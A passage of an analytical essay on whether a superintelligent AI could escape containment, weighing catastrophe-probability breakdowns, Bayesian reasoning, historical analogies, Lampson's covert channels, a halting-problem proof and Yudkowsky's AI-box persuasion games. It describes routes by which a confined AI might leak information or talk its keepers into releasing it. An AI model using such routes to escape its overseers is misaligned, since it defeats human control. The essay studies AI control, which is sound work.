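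| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. He was unsure of this estimate and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

Small changes to the estimates can double the answer. If the first five figures were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product would be a little over 10%. Few people can tell whether they believe something at 40% or at 46%, so the result depends heavily on differences too small for most people to judge. But the breakdown does show readers where they disagree. Someone who accepts the first four premises but thinks people would usually regain control disagrees with the fifth, and can argue about that one.

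The six premises are about systems that people have chosen to deploy, so none of them covers escape from containment. The fifth is the closest to this dispute, because it is about whether people could stop a system that was already acting against them.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should entirely avoid estimating an outcome's probability by listing the stages that must all happen first, giving each a probability, and multiplying. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that this method can produce a small number for almost any outcome, including ones that go on to happen.

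Its example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee because Trump would have to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

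The main error in Yudkowsky's list, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is forgetting that the probability of each later stage must assume success at the earlier ones. A Trump who had already won four stages would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Arbital adds that even a forecaster who knows this will find it hard to revise the later probabilities enough, because the earlier victories are still imaginary.

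Stages can also turn out to be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates beforehand. People also prefer to give each stage a probability near the middle of the range, so a sceptic can push the probability of almost any claim towards zero by dividing it into more stages.

The 25% figure is harder to defend than the 2%. One surprising nomination doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, and Arbital acknowledges that a low figure may have been reasonable in August.

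Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right answer if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, because this is just the conjunction rule with more terms. Yudkowsky, who says he has never used this style of reasoning, therefore goes too far in calling it "a doomed methodology". He had also criticised Kaufman's estimates of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In a reply printed in *The multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman said that his probabilities had been conditional all along, but admitted that his write-up hadn't made this clear.

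In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argues that an author who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards an answer of 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's version with three premises also came to about 5%, which Soares finds suspiciously close to the middle of that range.

The agreement between Carlsmith's two versions can also count in his favour. If he had been picking middling numbers, the shorter version should have given a much higher answer. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because anyone who writes both versions will notice a mismatch and be tempted to remove it. Soares tried the test on himself and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to correct fully for the number of steps.

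Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day a person will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone judging this should estimate the probability of each part and multiply. Other claims take skill to divide in a way that reflects how conjunctive they are. If one hidden factor would make several steps succeed together, that factor should be a separate premise.

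Carlsmith also doubted that his premises left out much of the danger. He and Soares could both name scenarios in which a premise fails and catastrophe still follows, such as people deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of scientific curiosity, but Carlsmith didn't think these made up close to half the risk.

Both men are partly right, and the hidden factor matters most for containment. Suppose a container has three layers and a system has a 10% chance of beating each one. If the layers are independent, the chance of beating all three is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is very capable, in which case it beats each layer 91% of the time. Otherwise, it beats each layer 1% of the time. The chance of beating any single layer is still 10%, but the chance of beating all three is about 7.5%, or 75 times higher. These numbers are again only illustrations,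 but they show why nobody should multiply the failure rates of separate layers without asking what could make them fail together. They also show why, if a system has quietly beaten the first layer, the estimate of its chance of beating the second should be much higher.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right

The probability also depends on which outcome an author breaks into steps. Carlsmith asked what would have to happen for catastrophe, but Soares thinks it is at least as natural to ask what would have to happen for survival. He imagines someone who believes survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If that person gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is 22.5%, so moderate probabilities for each step now make catastrophe likely.

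Carlsmith answered that the argument then depends entirely on whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive. There is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years, or with a mediocre research culture if the problem is easy. This is the earlier objection about unnecessary stages, applied to the pessimist's list.

Soares gave a longer list of his own in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). He put the probability of ruin above 90% because he thought survival required the state of the world, the technical work and the organisations building AI all to be in good order, and each of these has many parts. He expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he granted that the parts are correlated, since people who can solve one of these problems are more likely to solve the others. He therefore accepted that survival is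 more probable than the product of the separate probabilities, and that adding items could never push it below the chance, which he thought was small, that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

In a comment on the essay, titotal, whose handicap chess games appear above, pointed out that Soares treats it as practically certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, but doesn't list this as a step in the argument. The omission is central to the containment dispute because a sceptic who doubts that the system would beat its operators has no listed step to which that doubt applies.

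Rob Bensinger, who edited the essay, replied with reasons for expecting humans to lose. He argued that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and that the Go program AlphaGo Zero overtook some 2,500 years of human study after about 72 hours of playing against itself. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the related argument that AI has several possible advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which could be enough for it to outperform them quickly. These are reasons to think that the system would be more capable than people, but, as in odds chess, greater ability isn't enough to show that it would win.

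The forecaster Eli Lifland shares part of Soares's complaint. He argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's breakdown may bias readers towards low numbers because it is framed around whether humanity avoids a catastrophe. He would rather ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which is harder to achieve.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed gaps in the usual case for catastrophe, and her list shows how much the choice of question matters. For each gap, she described what the world might look like if that gap mattered. In one world, some AI systems try to increase Amazon's market share within the law. People buy far too much, but killing everyone is never the systems' best way to reach their goal. Grace concluded that enough gaps might close to make the danger a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone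 would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

A reader of the list proposed reversing it by asking, for each of Grace's worlds, whether humanity would be secure in it and, if not, what obstacles would remain. This produces a long list of obstacles that people would have to overcome, and the reader put the risk at about 80%. Another reader objected that the number of obstacles means little, because a few deeper questions, such as how fast AI improves, settle most of them together.

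The reversal is a useful check on anyone who treats a gap in the argument for catastrophe as an argument for safety. However, it changes the question, because a world that isn't permanently secure may still be one in which no AI ever escapes. For a particular container, the safe outcome has its own short list of requirements: the barriers work, the staff follow the rules, and somebody notices if either fails. Critics and defenders can both estimate the probability of safety from this list and the probability of escape from a list of what the system needs, and the two should add up to 100%. Someone who gets 5% for escape and 20% for safety can't be right about both, and should find out which steps are unnecessary or wrongly estimated.

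### When a search finds no path

Critics often offer a more direct kind of evidence, which is that people have looked for a way out and haven't found one. How much this should lower someone's estimate depends on how good the searchers are. Let p be the credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) that a usable path exists before the search, and let d be the chance that the searchers would find it if it did. Assume also that they never report a path that doesn't work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

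P(path exists, given that nobody found one) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that a path exists and the searchers miss it. The denominator is the total chance that they find nothing, either because they miss a path or because none exists. With p at 50% and d at 80%, the result is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%. The inputs in this table, too, are only illustrations.

| Credence before the search | Chance of finding an existing path | Credence after finding none |
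|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 47% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 10% | 89% |

People who defend the escape claim think the 10% rows apply when the system is much more capable than the people searching. They worry about the escape paths that humans can't find, so they think a human search that finds nothing provides almost no reassurance.

Critics reply that this protects the claim from any test. If a team finds a path, the defender is right, and if the team finds nothing, the defender says the team wasn't clever enough. Under the formula, someone who starts at 50% and thinks the searchers have a 10% chance of finding an existing path expects them to succeed 5% of the time, which would raise the credence to 100%, and to fail 95% of the time, which would lower it to 47%. The average over both results is still 50%. So a small reduction after a failed search is consistent, provided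 that the defender also expects success to be rare. The complaint is fair if the defender treats a discovered path as evidence for the claim but a failed search as no evidence at all, which is inconsistent.

The critics' complaint is stronger against the defender's initial credence. If searches can hardly change that credence, nearly all the support for the claim has to come from somewhere else, and a defender who starts at 90% needs to explain what that figure is based on.

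Repeating the search can provide more evidence. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of finding an existing path, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 65%, and ten failures lower a 50% credence that a path exists to about 26%. If all ten teams have the same training and the same blind spots, the later failures add almost no evidence.

The value of d also depends on the container. It could be much higher for a multiple-choice channel than for a system with a web browser and permission to run its own code. Critics and defenders can therefore agree about how clever the AI is and still expect a search of the first container to provide much stronger evidence than a search of the second.

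One way to estimate d is to hide known flaws in a copy of the container and count how many the searchers find. Finding eight in ten would give an estimate of 0.8, which supports the critics, while finding one in ten would support the defenders. But testers can only plant kinds of flaw they already know about, and the defenders' claim is mostly about unknown kinds.

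## Claims without a known mechanism in medicine, geology and computer security

Doctors and geologists have often had to decide whether to believe in an effect that nobody could explain. People who argue for an unexplained claim like to cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Alfred Wegener, who told geologists that continents move. Experts rejected both men partly because neither could say how his effect worked, but the usual account gives only that reason and leaves out how much other evidence each man had.

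### Handwashing in Vienna

Childbed fever, a form of sepsis, killed many women in nineteenth-century maternity wards. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. From 1840, medical students and junior doctors trained in Clinic 1 and midwives trained in Clinic 2. The day of the week largely determined which clinic admitted a woman, but many more women died in Clinic 1. In 1847 Semmelweis, an assistant physician there, concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies to their patients, and he made the staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

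Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) recalculated Semmelweis's monthly figures for Clinic 1 in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*.

| Period | Situation in Clinic 1 | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | Frequent autopsies, no chlorine washing | 2,117 of 18,793 women | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | A different assistant physician, few autopsies | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% |
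| April 1847 | Semmelweis back in the post | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Washing begins in the middle of the month | 36 of 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Chlorine washing | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% |

The fall to 4.9% came before anyone washed, but Semmelweis could still explain it by the change of staff. His replacement and the students under him rarely did autopsies, and deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who did them regularly, came back. The hospital had unintentionally removed the suspected cause, restored it and removed it again, and each time the death rate changed as the theory predicted.

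Semmelweis had other evidence too. His colleague Jakob Kolletschka died in March 1847 after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of the fever. Nearly all women with a very long early labour in Clinic 1 fell ill, while equally long labours in Clinic 2 did no harm. Semmelweis estimated that a woman with such a labour in Clinic 1 might have at least 30 internal examinations.

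The comparison between the clinics isn't entirely fair, because healthier women tried to avoid Clinic 1 due to its reputation and nobody recorded how healthy patients were on arrival. In bad months the hospital also moved sick women from Clinic 1 to other wards, where their deaths did not count toward the clinic's total. Stang and colleagues consider it unrealistic that such transfers produced the improvement, because the hospital would have had to lose track of about 360 deaths in 1848, eight times as many as it recorded in the clinic that year.

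Semmelweis did offer a partial mechanism, claiming that hands carried something from corpses and that chlorine removed it. But he couldn't say what it was or how it caused a fever, and Louis Pasteur didn't culture the bacterium from a patient until about 30 years later. Until then, a doctor who accepted the claim had to give up the leading theories of the disease, which blamed bad air or atmospheric and cosmic influences, without getting a new one. Stang and colleagues count this among the reasons Semmelweis failed to persuade the leading obstetricians. They also mention that statistics was new to medicine, that he didn't publish his main work until 1861, and that he insulted his opponents.

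The death rates persuaded many doctors before Pasteur supplied a mechanism, but the lack of one probably slowed acceptance. A journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* (1852), already called the evidence from Vienna overwhelming. By 1864 the obstetrician Joseph Späth, whom Semmelweis had regarded as a principal opponent, had changed his mind. He observed that virtually all obstetricians were convinced, although few admitted it openly.

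### Moving continents

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. His evidence included coastlines that fit together, matching fossils and rock formations on different continents, and traces of ancient climates that did not match the continents' present latitudes. To explain the movement, he suggested forces arising from the Earth's rotation, but calculations showed that they were too small. The US Geological Survey (USGS) calls this a fatal weakness of the theory. It adds that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys was right to object to Wegener's picture of continents ploughing through the ocean floor.

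Jeffreys refuted the mechanism Wegener had proposed, but the continents were moving anyway. According to plate tectonics, today's theory, they move on large plates that include the ocean floor, so they don't need to plough through it.

The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says American geologists rejected the theory of drifting continents because of their earlier commitments, not because it lacked a cause. Geologists argued at length about possible causes, and many thought that the British geologist Arthur Holmes had found the right one. He proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and that these currents carry the continents. Scientists now accept this in outline. Yet American geologists remained hostile. Oreskes says they disliked theories that started from one grand idea and then looked for evidence. Drift also conflicted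 with a model of how the crust floats that had worked very well across the United States, and with the principle that geologists should interpret the past by what they see in the present.

Her best evidence that they weren't simply waiting for a mechanism is the explanation they accepted instead. In 1933 two geologists proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk, which would explain the matching fossils. The idea became popular, although the fossils were the only sign that the bridges had existed.

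Even so, some geologists did demand a force. David Attenborough, a student in the late 1940s, remembered asking a lecturer why the course left out continental drift. The lecturer sneered that he might think about it if Attenborough could prove that a force could move continents. Holmes had already published his proposal and put it in a textbook, so the lecturer either didn't know about it or wanted proof rather than a plausible candidate. The physicist James Trefil names two main objections to drift, the missing mechanism and doubt about whether the data supported Wegener at all.

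Measurements settled the dispute over continental drift. In the 1950s, magnetism preserved in old rocks showed that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved, and comparisons between India and Australia pointed to the continents. Geophysicists then reasoned that if new ocean floor forms at ridges and spreads outwards while the Earth's magnetic field keeps reversing, the floor should carry parallel stripes of opposite magnetisation. By 1966 they had confirmed this in surveys funded by the US Navy. Geologists revived Holmes's idea at the same time, so they had a possible cause in view when they accepted drift. But the stripes showed only that the sea floor was spreading, not how strong the driving forces were, and the details of those forces are still poorly understood.

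The expanding-Earth theory, a rival to continental drift, shows when critics are right to hold a missing mechanism against a claim. In 1889 and 1909 Roberto Mantovani proposed that a single continent had broken up because the Earth was expanding. This explains the fit of the coastlines as well as drift does, and supporters later extended it to an Earth that the continents had once covered completely. Continental crust makes up about 40% of the surface, so that Earth would have had about 63% of its present radius and a quarter of its present volume. With the same mass, its average density would have been about 22 grams per cubic centimetre, close to that of osmium, the densest element. If its mass was smaller, the rest must have been added later, and supporters never convincingly explained where it came from.

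Even in the 1920s, continental drift was in a better position than the expansion hypothesis. Geologists knew that Scandinavia was still rising after its ice sheet had melted, which was evidence that the rock beneath the crust yields to slow pressure. But they had not agreed on a force that could move continents sideways. Expansion needed a cause that conflicted with well-tested physics, and no independent measurements were strong enough to outweigh that conflict.

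The cases of Semmelweis and Wegener also don't show how often a claim without a known mechanism turns out to be true. Both men are famous because they were right, and few people remember the false claims that experts rejected for lack of a mechanism.

### The heart-rhythm drugs

Doctors have also made the opposite mistake of trusting a mechanism that seemed obvious. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths, but nobody knew whether they did.

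The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient to see whether they suppressed the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), they did so in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989. For the main comparison, the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. This design favored the drugs, because the middle step of the argument, that the drugs suppress extra beats, was true of everyone in the comparison.

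After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. An abstract of the final results, which the Heart Rhythm Society reproduces as *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | On encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
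|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs did the most harm in the category they were supposed to help. The investigators wrote in the final report that they still didn't know the mechanism behind the extra deaths, but nobody thought this was a reason to keep prescribing the drugs to such patients. Randomly assigning patients and counting deaths was enough to overturn a good explanation, even though the investigators had no better one.

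The original argument had evidence that extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death and that the drugs suppressed them. Its conclusion failed because suppressing a warning sign does not necessarily remove the danger, and because a drug can have other effects. A proposed escape path can fail in the same way even if every step looks sound, and so can an argument that a container is safe because each of its barriers works.

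### How much mechanism medicine requires

The best-known guidance on accepting a causal claim without a known mechanism is *The Environment and Disease* (1965), by Austin Bradford Hill, the English statistician who helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. It lists nine things for doctors to consider when deciding whether something associated with a disease causes it: the strength of the association, its consistency, its specificity, whether the cause comes first, whether more exposure brings more disease, biological plausibility, coherence with known facts, experiment, and analogy. Hill thought plausibility was helpful but "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd for a ship's passenger to blame typhus on the vermin on other passengers, although lice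 do carry typhus.

Hill's strongest example is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national death rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected fraction of one. Deaths from other cancers and from all other causes were close to normal. The excess deaths were all among men who worked in the chemical processes, and there was no excess among men who joined after the refinery made certain changes in 1923. When Hill spoke, nobody had identified the substance responsible, but he doubted that any of his listeners would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

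Hill distinguished plausibility from coherence, which means that a causal claim should not seriously conflict with what people already know about the disease. This is a weaker demand than asking for a mechanism. It distinguishes continental drift, which lacked an agreed cause, from the expanding Earth hypothesis, which contradicted physics. Hill did not treat any of his nine considerations as an absolute requirement.

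The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson took a stricter view, now called the Russo-Williamson thesis, in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine typically takes evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. A correlation can come from chance, biased data or a third factor that causes both things. A mechanism can be real and still make no difference overall, because another process cancels it out. Each kind of evidence can therefore catch errors in the other. On this view, Semmelweis's contemporaries had some reason to hold back, because he had evidence of a correlation but not of a mechanism.

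One objection to demanding a mechanism is that doctors have established many causal claims without knowing one. The philosopher Jeremy Howick makes this point in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011). Surgeons had good reason to believe in general anaesthesia long before anyone could explain it, and people took aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Howick also thinks that doctors often know too little about the body to reason reliably from mechanisms. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a standard example.

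Defenders of the thesis can answer the first objection with a distinction that Phyllis Illari drew in 2011 between evidence that a mechanism exists and knowledge of how it works. The thesis requires only the evidence. Patients reliably fall unconscious after inhaling ether, which is very good evidence that ether does something to the brain. This answer saves the thesis but weakens it. If a good enough trial can show by itself that a mechanism must exist, then requiring a mechanism adds little, and Howick and his opponents no longer disagree much.

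For the dispute about AI, Illari's distinction is more useful than the thesis. A person can support the claim that some escape path exists without being able to describe it. In medicine, however, the evidence that an unknown mechanism exists usually comes from having seen its effect, as when doctors saw patients given ether fall unconscious.

### Two norms in computer security

Security engineers follow two rules about unknown mechanisms that seem to contradict each other. People who report a software flaw often have to include a working demonstration, but people who design a system should assume that it contains flaws nobody has found.

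It makes sense for software maintainers to demand a demonstration because they receive many reports, most of which may be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used program curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Checking each report takes skilled people away from other work. Someone who has found a real flaw can usually demonstrate it without much work, so the rule filters out many false reports and few true ones. Maintainers relax it when a fix is easy, and will often correct an obvious programming error without asking whether anyone could exploit it.

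Designers, by contrast, claim that a system is secure against every possible attack, which no demonstration can prove, though one successful attack can disprove it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. A designer who has searched for a flaw and found none has therefore learned little, and is better off planning for attacks that someone cleverer will find.

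Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset* describes the habit of mind this takes. He remembered a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on a card, and the company posted a tube of live ants to it. Schneier noticed, as most people would not, that the company would send ants to anybody whose address he wrote on the card. He argued that engineers normally think about how to make things work, but security requires them to think about how things can be made to fail.

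In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue that MIRI published in 2017, Yudkowsky uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking each one. He thinks this isn't enough, because the attack that succeeds may be one the designer never imagined. He describes a deeper skill, which is to build a system whose safety rests on as few assumptions as possible. For example, instead of only guarding a file of passwords against thieves, a better designer stores just scrambled versions that are good enough to check a login, so the passwords have some protection even if a thief gets the file in a way the designer didn't foresee.

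In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected a large share of web traffic. The internet company Cloudflare tried to find out whether an attacker could use it to steal a server's private key, the secret that proves the server's identity. Its engineers failed to steal the key after extensive testing and thought it might be impossible. Cloudflare then set up a vulnerable server and invited the public to try, and outsiders obtained the key within hours. The failure of a competent team had been weak evidence that the attack was impossible, and Cloudflare learned this quickly because it could run a harmless public test.

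Sceptics of AI escape tend to apply the maintainer's rule, while people who defend the claim that AI will escape tend to apply the designer's. Both can be right, because the rules suit different claims. The maintainer's rule suits a claim that a particular container has a hole in it, where it is fair to ask for a demonstration or at least a specific path. But anyone who claims that a container will hold a very capable system is in the designer's position, and can't support the claim by pointing out that nobody has described a way through. Babcock and colleagues followed the designer's rule when they proposed layers of containment without knowing which layer would fail.

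Defenders sometimes read a probability into the designer's rule, which only tells engineers how to build. Engineers who assume that their software has undiscovered flaws still release it, because they also expect that many flaws will never be found, that finding them takes time and money, and that other defences will limit the damage. The rule also assumes there is an attacker, which is reasonable on the internet, where attackers are plentiful, but not obviously so for a confined AI system.

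### Observation in place of a mechanism

When people rightly accepted an effect they couldn't fully explain, they had seen it many times under varied conditions. The best evidence came when someone changed the suspected cause and the effect changed too, as in Clinic 1 and at the Welsh refinery. Geologists couldn't run that kind of test on continents, but they had made a risky prediction about the sea floor and found the stripes where they expected them.

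Before 2026, the claim that a capable AI would escape had only the weakest form of this substitute for a mechanism. Known flaws in sandboxes and virtual machines showed that some containers can be escaped. The evidence from AI systems themselves came from experiments and a few isolated episodes during testing. Nobody had a long series of data, comparable to a refinery's death records, on how often confined systems escaped well-built containers. Nor did anyone have data on whether they escaped more often as they became more capable, which would have been the equivalent of Hill's rising dose. Nobody could observe systems far beyond human ability, because none existed.

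This makes Semmelweis a poor precedent for the escape claim as it stood then. He had observed a large, repeated effect but had only a rough idea of its cause. Defenders of the escape claim had plausible types of route, such as software flaws and manipulated staff, but had observed hardly any effect. They were more like the cardiologists before CAST, who had reasoned sensibly but hadn't measured the outcome. Sceptics who were confident that a well-designed container would hold such a system were in the same position, because they hadn't observed that outcome either.

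## Proofs and role-play experiments about confining a superior intelligence

No AI system far above human ability is available to test, so people have argued about confinement from thought experiments and a mathematical proof, or have asked a human to play the AI. These methods lead to a conclusion about escape without describing how it would happen, much as someone can forecast that Stockfish will win a chess game without knowing which moves it will play.

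### The fast prisoner and the leakproof world

The engineer Eric Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their output. Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that within a few years, as the readers experienced time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

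Vinge assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, that the masters read the advice and act on it, and that enough thinking time will produce advice that works. The last assumption is the weakest. At that speed, ten years for the prisoner are about five minutes for the masters. If the masters need a minute to answer each message, the prisoner gets only about five answers in that decade. It can prepare each message carefully but gets little feedback on how the masters react. The argument is stronger if the conversation goes on for weeks, since one working day for the masters gives the prisoner about 900 years.

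Vinge also thought speed was the less important kind of superiority. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight, and he expected the most advanced machines to differ from people in more than speed. But he made no separate argument about confining those machines, and presumably thought they could do whatever a fast human could.

The philosopher David Chalmers examined a more careful design. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about one of his talks, he presented simulated worlds as both the most plausible and the safest route to very advanced AI. Developers would build the AI inside a simulation, give it no outside input and go slowly. They would also rule out "red pills" (a reference to the film *The Matrix*), meaning anything the AI could do inside the simulation to get out.

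In a 2010 article, Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulated world would be useless, because people have to observe the simulation to get anything from it, and observing it lets information out. They can presumably also release the system, for example by connecting it to the internet. A system that understood human psychology, from conversation or just from reading human texts, could work out what would make them do so. Chalmers thought that a system far beyond human ability would almost certainly get out if it wanted to.

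A useful system must let out some information, but information can leave a container without the system leaving too. To get from the leak to an escape, Chalmers must also assume that some message or behaviour would make these particular keepers let the system out, and that the system could find it. He didn't derive this assumption from anything more basic, although a footnote refers readers to Yudkowsky's role-play games, described below. He still thought simulated worlds were almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body, and that they might hold early systems long enough for people to study them.

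### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists had been studying leaks from confined programs for decades. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson of Xerox considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Some leaks are obvious, such as a file that the owner can open later, but others are harder to notice. The program could encode information in the bill for its services, or it could alternate between computing and using the disk, so that another program could read a message in the computer's changing performance. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert, because it wasn't intended to carry information.

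A program that never calls another program can't leak, but Lampson considered this rule quite impractical. He proposed instead that any program it calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The customer, not the program, should determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. If that is too inefficient, the customer can limit how much information a covert channel carries and accept a small leak.

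None of these rules requires anyone to predict what the program will do. Lampson wanted to confine any program, and he did it by blocking channels. The weakness is that somebody has to list the channels first. Lampson listed the ones he could think of, but he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

Lampson's rules also leave open the channel that worried Vinge and Chalmers. The customer still receives the program's answer, which could persuade them to do something unwise.

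### The proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes the stronger argument that containment is impossible in principle because of the limits of computing. The paper calls a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running any program R on any input D would harm humans.

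The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and always works.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, carries out a fixed harmful action.
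3. Running T harms nobody, because T only computes and is isolated from the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans if T stops, and otherwise does not.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T stops. If the answer is no, T runs for ever.
5. Harm can therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Since no procedure can do that, Harm can't exist.

For example, T could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so a perfect harm checker would have to solve that open problem to decide whether this short program is dangerous.

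To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem as they define it.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that any proposed checker must fail on some program, which needn't be the one somebody wants to contain. Alfonseca and colleagues' own example is the "busy beaver", a program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before stopping. No procedure can recognise every busy beaver, but mathematicians had already identified those of the smallest sizes.

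A checker could also avoid dangerous mistakes by answering "don't know" in hard cases, if the operators then blocked those programs. This would block some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. The theorem doesn't rule out this overcautious strategy, because its definition of "containable" requires a strategy to allow every harmless program as well as stop every harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove safety properties for restricted classes of programs. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't work under such restrictions, but that is an argument about usefulness and doesn't follow from the proof.

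A barrier also doesn't need to predict what it blocks. Unplugging a network cable stops every message that would have gone through it, whatever the program has computed. Step 3 depends on this. T can be any program, even a superintelligent one, and it counts as harmless in the proof because it is isolated. All the harm comes from the extra action HaltHarm can take, and a container is meant to make such actions unavailable. The proof therefore assumes that isolation works, so it can't show that a system would escape.

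The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies equally to the apps on a phone, and they acknowledge that people use phones every day without any formal guarantee and are right to feel safe. They doubt that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't answer the question. Their result does rule out a universal procedure that could determine whether any given AI system is safe.

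### Yudkowsky's AI-box games

Yudkowsky ran his role-play games in response to people who said they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say to make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat and pay the other player, the gatekeeper, if he failed to talk his way out. In March 2002 he played Nathan Russell for $10, and in July he played David McFadzean for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out.

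Those two games had few agreed rules beyond secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set:

- The AI player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- Only a voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may be illogical, drop out of character or simply keep refusing.
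- The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or advice from friends.
- The AI player decides the result of any test inside the story. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and it works.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

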